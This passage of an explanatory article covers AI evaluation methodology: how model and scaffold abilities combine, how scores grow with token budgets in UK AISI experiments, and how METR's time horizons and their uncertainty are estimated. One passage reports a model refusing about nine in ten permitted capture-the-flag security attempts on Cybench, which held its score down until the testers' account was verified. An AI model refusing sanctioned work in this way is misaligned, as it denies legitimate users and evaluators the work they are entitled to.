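Giving each agent its own ability amounts to adding a free correction for every pair of model and scaffold. If additivity failed badly, the additive formula should predict much worse than this, but on the first two benchmarks it predicts only slightly worse. The losses on SWE-bench Pro and GSO are larger but have little to do with additivity, because with a single scaffold the sum is the model's ability plus a constant, and both methods can make the same predictions. The difference there presumably comes from the priors or the fitting procedure.

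This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ability of a scaffold that occurs only once can be set to whatever value makes the formula fit. The test on new pairs avoids this problem because the scaffold's ability must be estimated from its results with other models. On that test, the additive formula clearly beats the baseline and comes close to a Rasch model fitted to all the data, including the hidden results (0.949 and 0.935). A baseline that included only the model's ability would have shown more directly how much the scaffold term contributes.

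AUC is also an insensitive measure for this purpose, because a moderate error in a scaffold's estimated ability changes the order of relatively few runs. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows that, across 17 benchmarks, giving every task the same difficulty still produces an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. For new pairs, the baseline reaches 0.852 on SWE-bench Verified without any information about the agent, because some tasks are much easier than others.

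Ge and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 30 new pairs on SWE-bench Verified. Before the agent attempts any task, the predicted sum is off by 0.79 logits on average. An error of that size would turn a 50% success rate into 69%, about the same as the whole effect of switching scaffolds in the invented example. Some of the error must come from imprecise estimates of the separate abilities, so it doesn't only reflect how far additivity fails. A prediction with this much error is a useful first guess about a new agent, but it can't settle which of two similar agents is better.

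Tests of other formulas support the same conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with several alternatives and again predicted hidden results. The sum scored 0.939. A bottleneck rule, under which an agent is only as good as the weaker of its two parts, scored 0.937, and so did a rule that takes the stronger part. These rules imply very different effects of a better scaffold on a given model, but the data barely distinguish them. A version that let some models be more sensitive to scaffolds than others scored 0.939, the same as the plain sum, which is modest evidence against one simple kind of interaction between model and scaffold.

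In the last check, Ge and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the Terminus 2 runs alone and compared the resulting abilities with the model abilities from the additive fit to all of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The correlation was 0.974, which they take as support for their reading of model ability. But the full data include the Terminus 2 runs, and with 38 models and 112 pairs, a model typically has Terminus 2 and about two other scaffolds. If those other scaffolds appear with no other model, the fit can assign them any ability, and the Terminus 2 run alone determines the model's estimate. The correlation would then be high whether or not additivity holds, and Ge and colleagues themselves suggest that the small number of scaffolds per model may explain the result.

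The formula also needs task difficulties, and predicting those for new tasks is harder. Ge and colleagues estimate them from the task description, the tests, the reference solution and the surrounding code. For new tasks on a familiar benchmark, their best combination of these inputs reaches an AUC of 0.76 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. A baseline that uses only each agent's average success rate reaches 0.66 to 0.73. When they hide a whole benchmark, the best AUC falls to 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO, compared with 0.91 on both for a fit that includes the hidden results.

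### When a scaffold suits one model

If the testers in the invented example ran B in scaffold 1 and it solved 50% of the tasks instead of the predicted 69%, that would be an interaction between model and scaffold. Scaffold 1 would help A by 0.81 logits and not help B. A would lead B by 0.41 logits in scaffold 1 and trail it by the same amount in scaffold 2, so the two would tie on a plain average. The testers couldn't say which model is better without naming a scaffold or choosing weights for several. With 100 tasks per run, even an interaction this large would be at the edge of what they could detect.

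Interactions between models and scaffolds may be getting more common. Ge and colleagues caution that additivity may stop holding as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. Leaderboards could also hide interactions, because teams choose which pairs to submit. If a team tries five models in its scaffold and submits only the best one, any gain from that model's special fit with the scaffold will look like the result of a better scaffold.

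A fully crossed experiment, which runs every model in every scaffold, removes this selection. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) used a framework called Corral to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b in two scaffolds across eight scientific domains. One scaffold was ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and the other used structured tool calls. The study included more than 25,000 runs, on tasks ranging from molecular simulation to identifying the ions in a chemical sample. In almost every domain, changing the model made more difference than changing the scaffold.

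Ríos-García and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicted task success from the AI model's knowledge and reasoning abilities, the scaffold, and the task's domain and breadth. They used IRT to estimate the abilities from the AI models' answers to separate sets of questions on each domain. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task's domain and breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. In the abstract, they attribute the 41.4% to the base model as a whole, although the figure is for reasoning ability specifically.

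The scaffold's share of variance depends on which models and scaffolds are compared, so a small share doesn't show that scaffolds hardly matter in general. In the invented two-by-two example with additive effects, the scaffold accounts for 80% of the variance in log-odds between the four pairs. If B were 4 logits better than A instead of 0.41, that share would fall to 4%, even though scaffold 1 would still be 0.81 logits better. The Corral experiment compared models released more than a year apart in two general-purpose scaffolds. Ge and colleagues cover a much wider range of scaffolds, with estimated abilities from −2.95 for a simple retrieval set-up to 1.45, although the extremes may partly reflect scaffolds with very few results.

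The Corral experiment is also evidence that the effect of elicitation depends on the task. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run, which they describe as an extreme form of scaffolding. When the task was building a machine-learning model to predict material properties, one or two steps from the earlier run were enough to raise performance above the baseline. In chemical analysis, working out molecular structures from spectra, and planning chemical syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. A single estimate of how much this help improves performance would therefore be wrong for at least some of the domains, and a scaffold ability estimated from bug fixes may not carry over to other work.

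### Results with no setting attached

All of these methods require knowing which scaffold produced each result. Leaderboards for coding agents usually name it, but most academic papers don't. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields, and obtained the full text of 4,766. They checked six settings: prompting strategy, reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tool use, scaffolding, and whether several agents worked together.

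Gringras and Salahshoor could assess 3,052 papers on every setting that applied, and only 36 of these papers (1.2%) reported all of those settings. Coding papers did best, at 2.4%. The rate has risen from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Of the papers where each setting applied, 72% reported prompting strategy, 21% reported reasoning mode and under 6% reported tool use. Gringras and Salahshoor add that papers report scaffolding "quite rarely".

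The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model extracted this information and the papers with accessible full text were not a random sample. Some of the papers that don't mention tools or a scaffold probably used neither, but a reader can't tell which.

If papers don't report their scaffolds, an analyst has to treat each one as having its own unknown scaffold. Comparisons between models within a paper are still useful if the models were tested with the same scaffold. But the paper's success rates can't be adjusted for elicitation or combined with those from other papers, because any difference between papers could be due to the scaffold.

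Gringras and Salahshoor ran into this problem with SWE-bench Verified, which they chose because it has unusually many public results. They tried to split the fall from a score of 80.8% to a hypothetical low of 9.9% into nine changes of model or setting. Only three of the nine steps use results measured on that benchmark, and all three also change the model's version or generation. For example, the step labelled as the scaffold's effect goes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it mixes the effects of model and scaffold, just like a comparison of A in scaffold 1 with B in scaffold 2.

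As a remedy, they propose a 13-item reporting checklist that includes scaffolding. But they want journals to make only three items compulsory: the exact model version, the level of capability the paper claims to test, and whether reasoning was switched on. A paper could report all three and still leave readers unable to tell how much of its result came from the scaffold.

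## Token budgets at the UK AI Security Institute: has the score levelled off?

Adding model ability to scaffold ability doesn't account for the token budget, and an agent that runs out of tokens fails in any scaffold. In one test from *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model with a budget of 115,000 output tokens passed only 1 of 48 runs because it used up its tokens before writing anything.

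A tester can look for this problem by raising the token budget until the score stops rising. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has done this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets of 5 million to 100 million per attempt.

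### The experiment

In the main experiment, each of six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, attempted the tasks in all five benchmarks using the same ReAct scaffold. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro test coding agents. FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many fields, and HealthBench Hard has medical conversations that a judge model marks against physicians' criteria.

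McFadyen and colleagues added results from two cybersecurity benchmarks that AISI had run earlier. One is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, in which an agent breaks into a system to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Ten models attempted the CTF suite and five attempted The Last Ones.

Each model made five attempts at each task in each of two conditions:

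- **With feedback**, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct (or how many points it had earned, on HealthBench), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct submission.
- **Without feedback**, the model learned only that its answer had been saved.

The cybersecurity tests used only the feedback condition. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When its working text passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part, so the attempt could continue beyond the context window.

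An attempt counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model can't identify which one. The success rate therefore estimates the chance that a model submits a correct answer at some point, which is higher than the chance that it gives a user the right answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

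### The success curve and its slope at the cap

For a task that is either solved or not, each attempt's score, plotted against tokens used, is 0 until the model first submits a correct answer and 1 from then on. Averaging these curves over all attempts gives the cumulative success curve, the share of attempts that succeed within t tokens. The curve ends at the cap, the largest budget tested.

McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at that end by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

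growth rate = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The growth rate is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rose from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million (invented figures), the growth rate would be 1.5 / log₁₀(2), or about 5 points. Growth below 1 point is classed as weak.

This threshold is very sensitive to chance. One point per tenfold increase in token budget is equivalent to 0.3 points over the last doubling. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, each curve comes from 500 attempts, so two successes during that doubling are enough to put it above the threshold. FrontierMath has 12 tasks and 60 attempts per curve, so a single success during that doubling gives a growth rate of 5.5 points per tenfold increase.

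A flat end to the curve is also weak evidence that growth has stopped. Even if the 60 attempts were independent, seeing no successes in the last doubling of the budget would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 5% in that doubling, or a growth rate of 16 points. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the uncertainty is larger.

### What the larger budgets added

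To see what typical evaluations miss, McFadyen and colleagues estimated the token budget that published evaluations usually use and measured how much scores rose between that budget and their own cap. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over the six models, with the spread across models after the ± sign. The typical budget for the two coding benchmarks is a range, so they measured from its upper end.

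| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain | Still rising at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | most newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 2 of 6 with feedback, 1 of 6 without |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9M to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | all 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5M to 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | mixed |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | none |
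| Cyber CTFs | n/a | 50M | n/a | all 10 |
| The Last Ones | n/a | 100M | n/a | 3 of 5 |

Extra tokens helped some models much more than others on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, where the spread in gains is nearly as large as the average gain. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earliest, so a comparison at 1 million tokens would understate the newer models' lead.

The pattern on SWE-bench Pro is probably mostly noise. Claude Opus 4.5's score was still rising only without feedback, and Claude Opus 4.6's only with feedback. Such inconsistency is expected when a couple of late successes determine whether a score counts as still rising.

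The small gains on the coding benchmarks depend on the token budget they are measured from. Terminal-Bench 2.0 limits attempts by time, and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to its longest limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this work for a wider audience, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on the two coding benchmarks by about 25%.

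The cybersecurity results continue an earlier finding. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. An average attempt at the larger budget cost around $10.

A low token cap mainly prevents agents from completing the longest tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. One recent model achieved an 80% success rate on cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about 4 hours with 50 million.

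### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that older models can't, because it solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or because it succeeds more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measure the three separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach.
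- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks.

They then estimate how much reach and reliability change from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty. Reach rose on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which leaves out The Last Ones. It rose by 49 points on the CTF tasks and 25 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but by only 3.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Reliability rose on every benchmark except HealthBench. The increase was 10 to 22 points on most of them and larger on FrontierMath, which has only 12 tasks, too few for a precise figure.

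Efficiency improved less evenly. The newest models needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on the CTF tasks and about two-thirds as many on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models can also solve harder tasks, which could hide savings, so McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. The savings remained on the four benchmarks that had shown them.

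Measured reach depends partly on reliability. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 26% chance of solving it at least twice in five attempts, and a 62% chance in ten. Measured reach therefore grows with the number of attempts, and some of the increase in reach between generations may come from better reliability on tasks that older models could already solve occasionally.

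The distinction matters for inferring ability because greater reach and reliability raise the level at which a curve flattens, while greater efficiency makes the curve rise sooner. At a low budget, both changes look like a higher score.

### When the protocol causes the plateau

A curve of score against token budget goes flat if attempts end before using their tokens. McFadyen and colleagues stop an attempt when a judge model finds that three or more submissions in a row give the same answer. Without feedback, this rule ended 98% of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-bench Pro. Only 2% of the attempts on Humanity's Last Exam used the full 5 million tokens. At the largest budgets, the curve for that benchmark therefore mainly reflects attempts that had already stopped, so it is weak evidence of what a model could do if it kept working.

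Feedback also affected whether scores levelled off. The average gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Claude Opus 4's score levelled off before the cap without feedback, but was still rising at the cap with feedback.

Starting a task again can also help when continuing the same attempt doesn't. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the tokens this way raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. A single attempt therefore levelled off well below what the same models could reach with the same number of tokens.

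HealthBench shows an even larger rise, from 50% to 78%, but judging errors could account for much of it. These errors don't cancel out when one passing score out of ten is enough, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they are symmetric and cancel out on average. On the answers they checked, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.24, and the pass mark was 0.38. If errors are independent and normally distributed, an answer that deserves 0.2 passes 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers passes 92% of the time. Errors cluster by question, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is much more reliable, because the judge accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

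Sometimes a score levels off for reasons unrelated to the token budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested security agents on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused about nine attempts in ten, so no token budget would have raised its score much. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, it scored 87.2%, though other conditions may have changed between the two runs.

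In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their own skill at a task into a program that takes little compute to run. Of 60 runs, 39 ended because the agent declared the job finished. One agent mistook a shortened display of its input for the whole file, answered 49 questions out of millions, and stopped with almost its entire budget left. Many other runs hit the cap, but letting them continue past it did not bring the programs up to the level of the underlying models.

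A score can also level off because the benchmark has too few hard tasks. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens. When success is close to 100%, more tokens can't raise it much, so the curve gives only a lower bound on ability.

### How high could the curve go?

Suppose the protocol is fixed and testers want to know where the curve will level off. They could fit a simple formula to the budgets they can afford:

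success = A × (1 − exp(−t/k))

Here t is the token budget, A is the ceiling that success approaches as the budget grows, and k is the budget at which success reaches 63% of that ceiling. The formula holds exactly if a share A of tasks is solvable in this setting and every solvable task has the same chance of being solved with each additional token.

In an invented example, a model solves 10 of 100 tasks with a budget of 0.5 million tokens, and 18 of another 100 tasks with a budget of 1 million. Under the formula, the success rate at 1 million divided by the rate at 0.5 million is 1 + exp(−0.5/k), with k in millions. The observed ratio is 1.8, so exp(−0.5/k) = 0.8 and k is 2.24 million. The ceiling is then 0.10 / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5.

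That looks like a clear answer, but a profile likelihood for A, with k refitted at each value, shows how little the data support it. Three points on the profile are enough to show the problem:

| Ceiling A | Refitted k | Loss of fit | 0.5M | 1M | 2M | 5M | 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6M | 0.4 | 11% | 16% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.2M | 0 | 10% | 18% | 30% | 45% | 49% |
| 1 | 4.9M | 0.02 | 10% | 18% | 33% | 64% | 87% |

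The percentages are the success rates each fit predicts at that budget. All three losses are far below the cutoff of 3.84, so the data are compatible both with a model that has almost reached its ceiling of 20% and with one that would eventually solve everything. The 95% interval for A runs from about 0.11 to 1, and the upper end is 1 only because a success rate can't exceed 100%. If all the tasks have a difficulty of 0, the three predictions for 10 million tokens correspond to abilities of −1.4, 0 and 1.9 logits.

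While t is small compared with k, the curve is close to a straight line with slope A/k. Short runs therefore mostly determine that ratio, and an analyst can double both A and k with little effect on the fit. The growth rate at the cap doesn't separate the two values either. At 1 million tokens, the three fits have growth rates of about 16, 27 and 29 points, so all three count as still rising, even though the first has only 4 points left to gain.

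### Choosing the next budget

The testers could repeat the same short runs on more tasks. If the success rates stayed at 10% and 18%, the testers would need about 17,000 tasks at each budget to rule out a ceiling of 1, and those runs could use 25 billion tokens.

A better choice is a budget at which the rival fits predict clearly different scores. The fits with ceilings of 0.5 and 1 differ by only 4 points at 2 million tokens and by 37 at 10 million. Raising the budget to 30 million would widen the gap to 50 points, but each run could cost three times as much.

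Suppose the testers run 20 new tasks at up to 10 million tokens each and the model solves 10. The loss of fit rises to about 9 at both A = 0.2 and A = 1, which rules out both values, and the interval for A shrinks to about 0.29 to 0.77. These runs use at most 200 million tokens, less than 1% of what the short runs would need. The interval is still wide, but more runs at 10 million tokens would narrow it efficiently.

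A tester with real data can likewise compute the profile, take the values of A near both ends of the interval, and plot the success rates they predict at larger budgets. The tester can then run a few tasks at a budget where the predictions differ by more than the sampling error. If the tester can't run tasks at that budget, they should report the interval instead of the best estimate.

AISI is working on a related idea, the "minimum informative budget". It looks for this budget by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising. It is also developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, but it lists whether such forecasts can work as an open question.

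### Several budgets from one attempt

The example used different tasks at each budget. In practice, testers usually run each attempt once, up to the cap, and use that run to work out the results at smaller budgets. This saves a lot of tokens, but the results at different budgets are not independent. An attempt that succeeds within 0.5 million tokens also counts as a success at 1 million, so the curve can never fall.

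Suppose the same figures had come from one set of 100 attempts. The right likelihood then uses three groups: 10 attempts that succeeded by 0.5 million tokens, 8 that succeeded between 0.5 million and 1 million, and 82 that hadn't succeeded by 1 million. The best fit is the same, but the interval for A runs from about 0.16 to 1, slightly narrower than before even though there are half as many attempts. This is because the 8 late successes are direct evidence that the curve was still rising, whereas two separate groups of tasks might differ by luck.

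Every point on such a curve comes from the same attempts. An analyst who reads off the scores at 20 budgets and fits them as 20 independent experiments counts each attempt 20 times, which makes the uncertainty intervals about four and a half times too narrow.

Kassianik and colleagues handled this correctly by taking completed runs, with caps of mostly $2.10 per attempt, and checking which would have succeeded within $0.80. To get an interval, they repeatedly drew a random sample of tasks and compared the scores at the two spending limits on each sample. On Cybench, spending beyond $0.80 added 18.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1), 10.3 points for DeepSeek v4 Flash and 2.6 points for GPT-5.5.

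DeepSeek v4 Pro gained nothing, but its runs had stopped at $0.75, so a cap of $0.80 applied afterwards could not change the result. Kassianik and colleagues warn that the lack of gain doesn't show that the model can't use a larger budget.

They also tested defensive work, with 31 questions about attacks recorded in a company's security logs. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained nothing from spending beyond $0.80, with an interval of 0.0 to 0.0. That interval understates the uncertainty, because resampling 31 zeros can only produce zeros. If these questions are a random sample of similar ones, up to 9% of similar questions might still benefit from more spending.

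Testing the model above the original cap required a separate run. That run, at $4.20, scored 0.9 points higher than the one at $2.10, with an interval of −4.9 to 6.9. The interval is wide partly because it includes random variation between the two runs, which cancels out when both scores come from the same run.

Cutting off a recorded run at a smaller budget also assumes that the agent would have worked the same way if given that budget. That is reasonable in Kassianik and colleagues' study, because the agents didn't know their cost limits. An agent that knows it has few tokens left might skip checks or submit an early guess. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, cautions that its success curves show when recorded runs succeed, not how agents perform when told to work within each budget.

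There is little evidence on how much seeing their token budget affects agents' performance. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* added a running count of used and remaining tokens to every tool result. Agents passed 12 of 16 runs with the count and 14 of 24 without it. The difference of 17 percentage points is not statistically significant, but with so few runs, a real effect of that size could easily go undetected.

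### The shape of the curve is an assumption

Every interval for the ceiling depends on the formula used to fit the results. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. In the invented example, a rise of 8 points per doubling also fits the two results perfectly. This rule predicts 45% at 10 million tokens, close to the 49% from the best exponential fit. At 100 million tokens it predicts 71%, while the exponential fit levels off at 50%. The rule has no ceiling, so its prediction would reach 100% at about 1.2 billion tokens.

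The budget that lets testers tell different ceilings apart may therefore be poorly suited to identifying the shape of the curve. If both predictions were exact, testers would need about 400 runs at 10 million tokens to distinguish the line from the exponential curve, but only about 20 runs at 100 million.

The exponential formula is also suspect because it gives all solvable tasks the same k. AISI's finding that longer tasks need far more tokens suggests that k varies widely. A curve that combines many values of k rises quickly at first, as the model solves the short tasks, and then keeps rising slowly for a long time. An analyst who fits a single k to the early part will tend to underestimate the ceiling.

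*PACE* (2026), a study of planning by AI agents in physical environments, fitted the exponential formula to real data. It measured success at ten budgets from 30 to 2,400 thinking tokens, with 100 tests at each. Success reached 14% at the largest budget, and the fitted ceiling was 14 to 16%. That range is too narrow to be a confidence interval, because a score of 14% from 100 tests has a standard error of 3.5 points. Success dipped at 450 and 900 tokens, which was possible because the results were for separate budgets rather than cumulative. The formula can't reproduce these dips. *PACE* suggests that they occurred either by chance or because an important step was lost when the reasoning was cut off.

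Testers don't need to choose a formula if they only want to know whether continuing an attempt is better than starting a new one. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied four agents in *When Agents Slow Down*, using 14 open-ended problems where a solution can keep improving, such as packing shapes tightly or making code run faster. They gave each session up to 100 million tokens, and if an agent stopped early, they restarted it from where it had left off.

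They used the Elo rating, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. They compared the best solutions found within different budgets, but excluded comparisons within a single session because the best solution found within the larger budget can never be worse there.

Independent attempts are a natural baseline because they gain exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem. If one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best. The odds are therefore 10 to 1 in favour of the first side, which equals a 400-point Elo gap.

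All four agents were still improving at 100 million tokens. At smaller budgets, several gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, but by the largest budgets, every agent's gain across all the problems combined had fallen below that rate. At that stage, continuing a session still raises the score, but spending the extra tokens on a new session would raise it more.

Higher scores were still possible on these problems. On one of them, taken from a programming contest, the agents levelled off within three days, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people learning from feedback as they work. Selection could explain some of the difference, because contestants who improve late are more likely to finish in the top ten.

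## METR's time horizons: estimating ability beyond the hardest tasks

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, has run short of tasks hard enough for the strongest models, as AISI has with its cyber suite. METR reports results as time horizons, which express ability in minutes and hours instead of logits or index points.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete with 50% probability. Length is measured by the time a skilled human needs, not the time the model spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

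### Human time as difficulty

The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on expert estimates. Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

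P(success) = sigmoid(slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length))

This is the two-parameter IRT model with the logarithm of human time as difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as ability. The slope corresponds to discrimination, but METR fits one slope per AI model instead of one per task.

METR's task difficulties come from outside the AI results, so they don't have the shift and scale ambiguities of the Epoch index. METR can fit each model separately and compare models that never attempted the same task. It can also give a task that no model has solved a definite place on the scale, whereas AI scores alone would give only a lower bound on its difficulty.

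METR has to assume that difficulty for AI models rises regularly with the time people need for a task. *BRIDGE* (2026) tests this by estimating difficulties from AI scores alone and comparing them with the human times for METR's tasks. A linear fit to the logarithm of human time explains 81% of the variance in difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. Much of that agreement probably comes from the wide range of task lengths, since almost any measure of difficulty would separate tasks of a few seconds from tasks of several hours.

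Within a narrower range, human time can be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and fitted it to 26 AI models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less extra ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

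If the line is allowed to bend, ability is again defined only up to a shift and scale, though a horizon in minutes is still well defined. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates, these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), more closely than their own horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability in arbitrary units than of task length.

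Their curve predicts held-out results better than the straight line, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two fits are nearly the same, so the bend explains little of the problems METR now has at the top of its scale.

### How the slope links the 50% and 80% horizons

On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, at 80%. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings, so the slope is 1.39 / 3.42, about 0.41 logits per doubling of task length.

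The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 2 to the power of (1.39 / slope). With a slope of 0.41, it is about a tenth of the 50% horizon; with a slope of 0.8, it would be about three-tenths. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in the length of task a user can entrust to them.

Extending the same curve to 99% gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 7 seconds, which reflects the formula more than the model's ability. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks and be very sensitive to broken ones.

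A model with a 50% success rate at some task length may always solve some tasks of that length and always fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always solved around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at one task are therefore far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. If attempts were independent, the rate under METR's formula would be about 60%.

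### Errors in the human times

A METR researcher estimates in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. For expert estimates, the range is a quarter to four times the true length. These errors matter most for long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and uses estimates for the other 26.

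Random errors in task times mix easy and hard tasks at each recorded length, which makes the fitted curve too shallow. This lowers 80% horizons and raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The longest recorded times are also likely to be overestimates, which raises those 50% horizons further.

To estimate the size of the bias, METR used a method called SIMEX: it added further random errors to the task lengths, refitted the horizons, and extended the resulting trend backwards to a hypothetical data set with no errors. This lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the estimate of its 80% horizon by 9%. Extending a trend backwards is risky, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60% for frontier models. A cruder check, capping every task at 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

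Another error, which SIMEX doesn't address, comes from METR averaging only the successful human attempts. A task that most people fail can still have a short recorded time if one person finishes it quickly.

### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours" and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The intervals have widened as models approached the top of it:

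| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 | 3.4 |

METR computes these intervals with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve to each sample. A profile likelihood shows more clearly why the upper ends of the intervals become so large.

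In an invented example, a model solves 42 of 50 one-hour tasks and 6 of 10 eight-hour tasks. The best fit has a slope of 0.42 and a horizon of 15.7 hours, almost twice the length of the longest task. Fixing the horizon at other values and refitting the slope gives this profile:

| Horizon | Refitted slope | Loss of fit | 1-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks | 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.73 | 3.4 | 81% | 32% | 10% |
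| 15.7 hours | 0.42 | 0 | 84% | 60% | 39% |
| 100 hours | 0.24 | 0.5 | 83% | 70% | 60% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.15 | 1.1 | 82% | 74% | 68% |

The percentages are predicted success rates. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted line, extended beyond the longest tasks, falls to 50%. A slightly flatter line reaches 50% at a much longer task length, so a horizon of 1,000 hours fits the results almost as well as one of 15.7 hours. The longer horizon only raises the predicted successes on the eight-hour tasks from 6 out of 10 to about 7.4.

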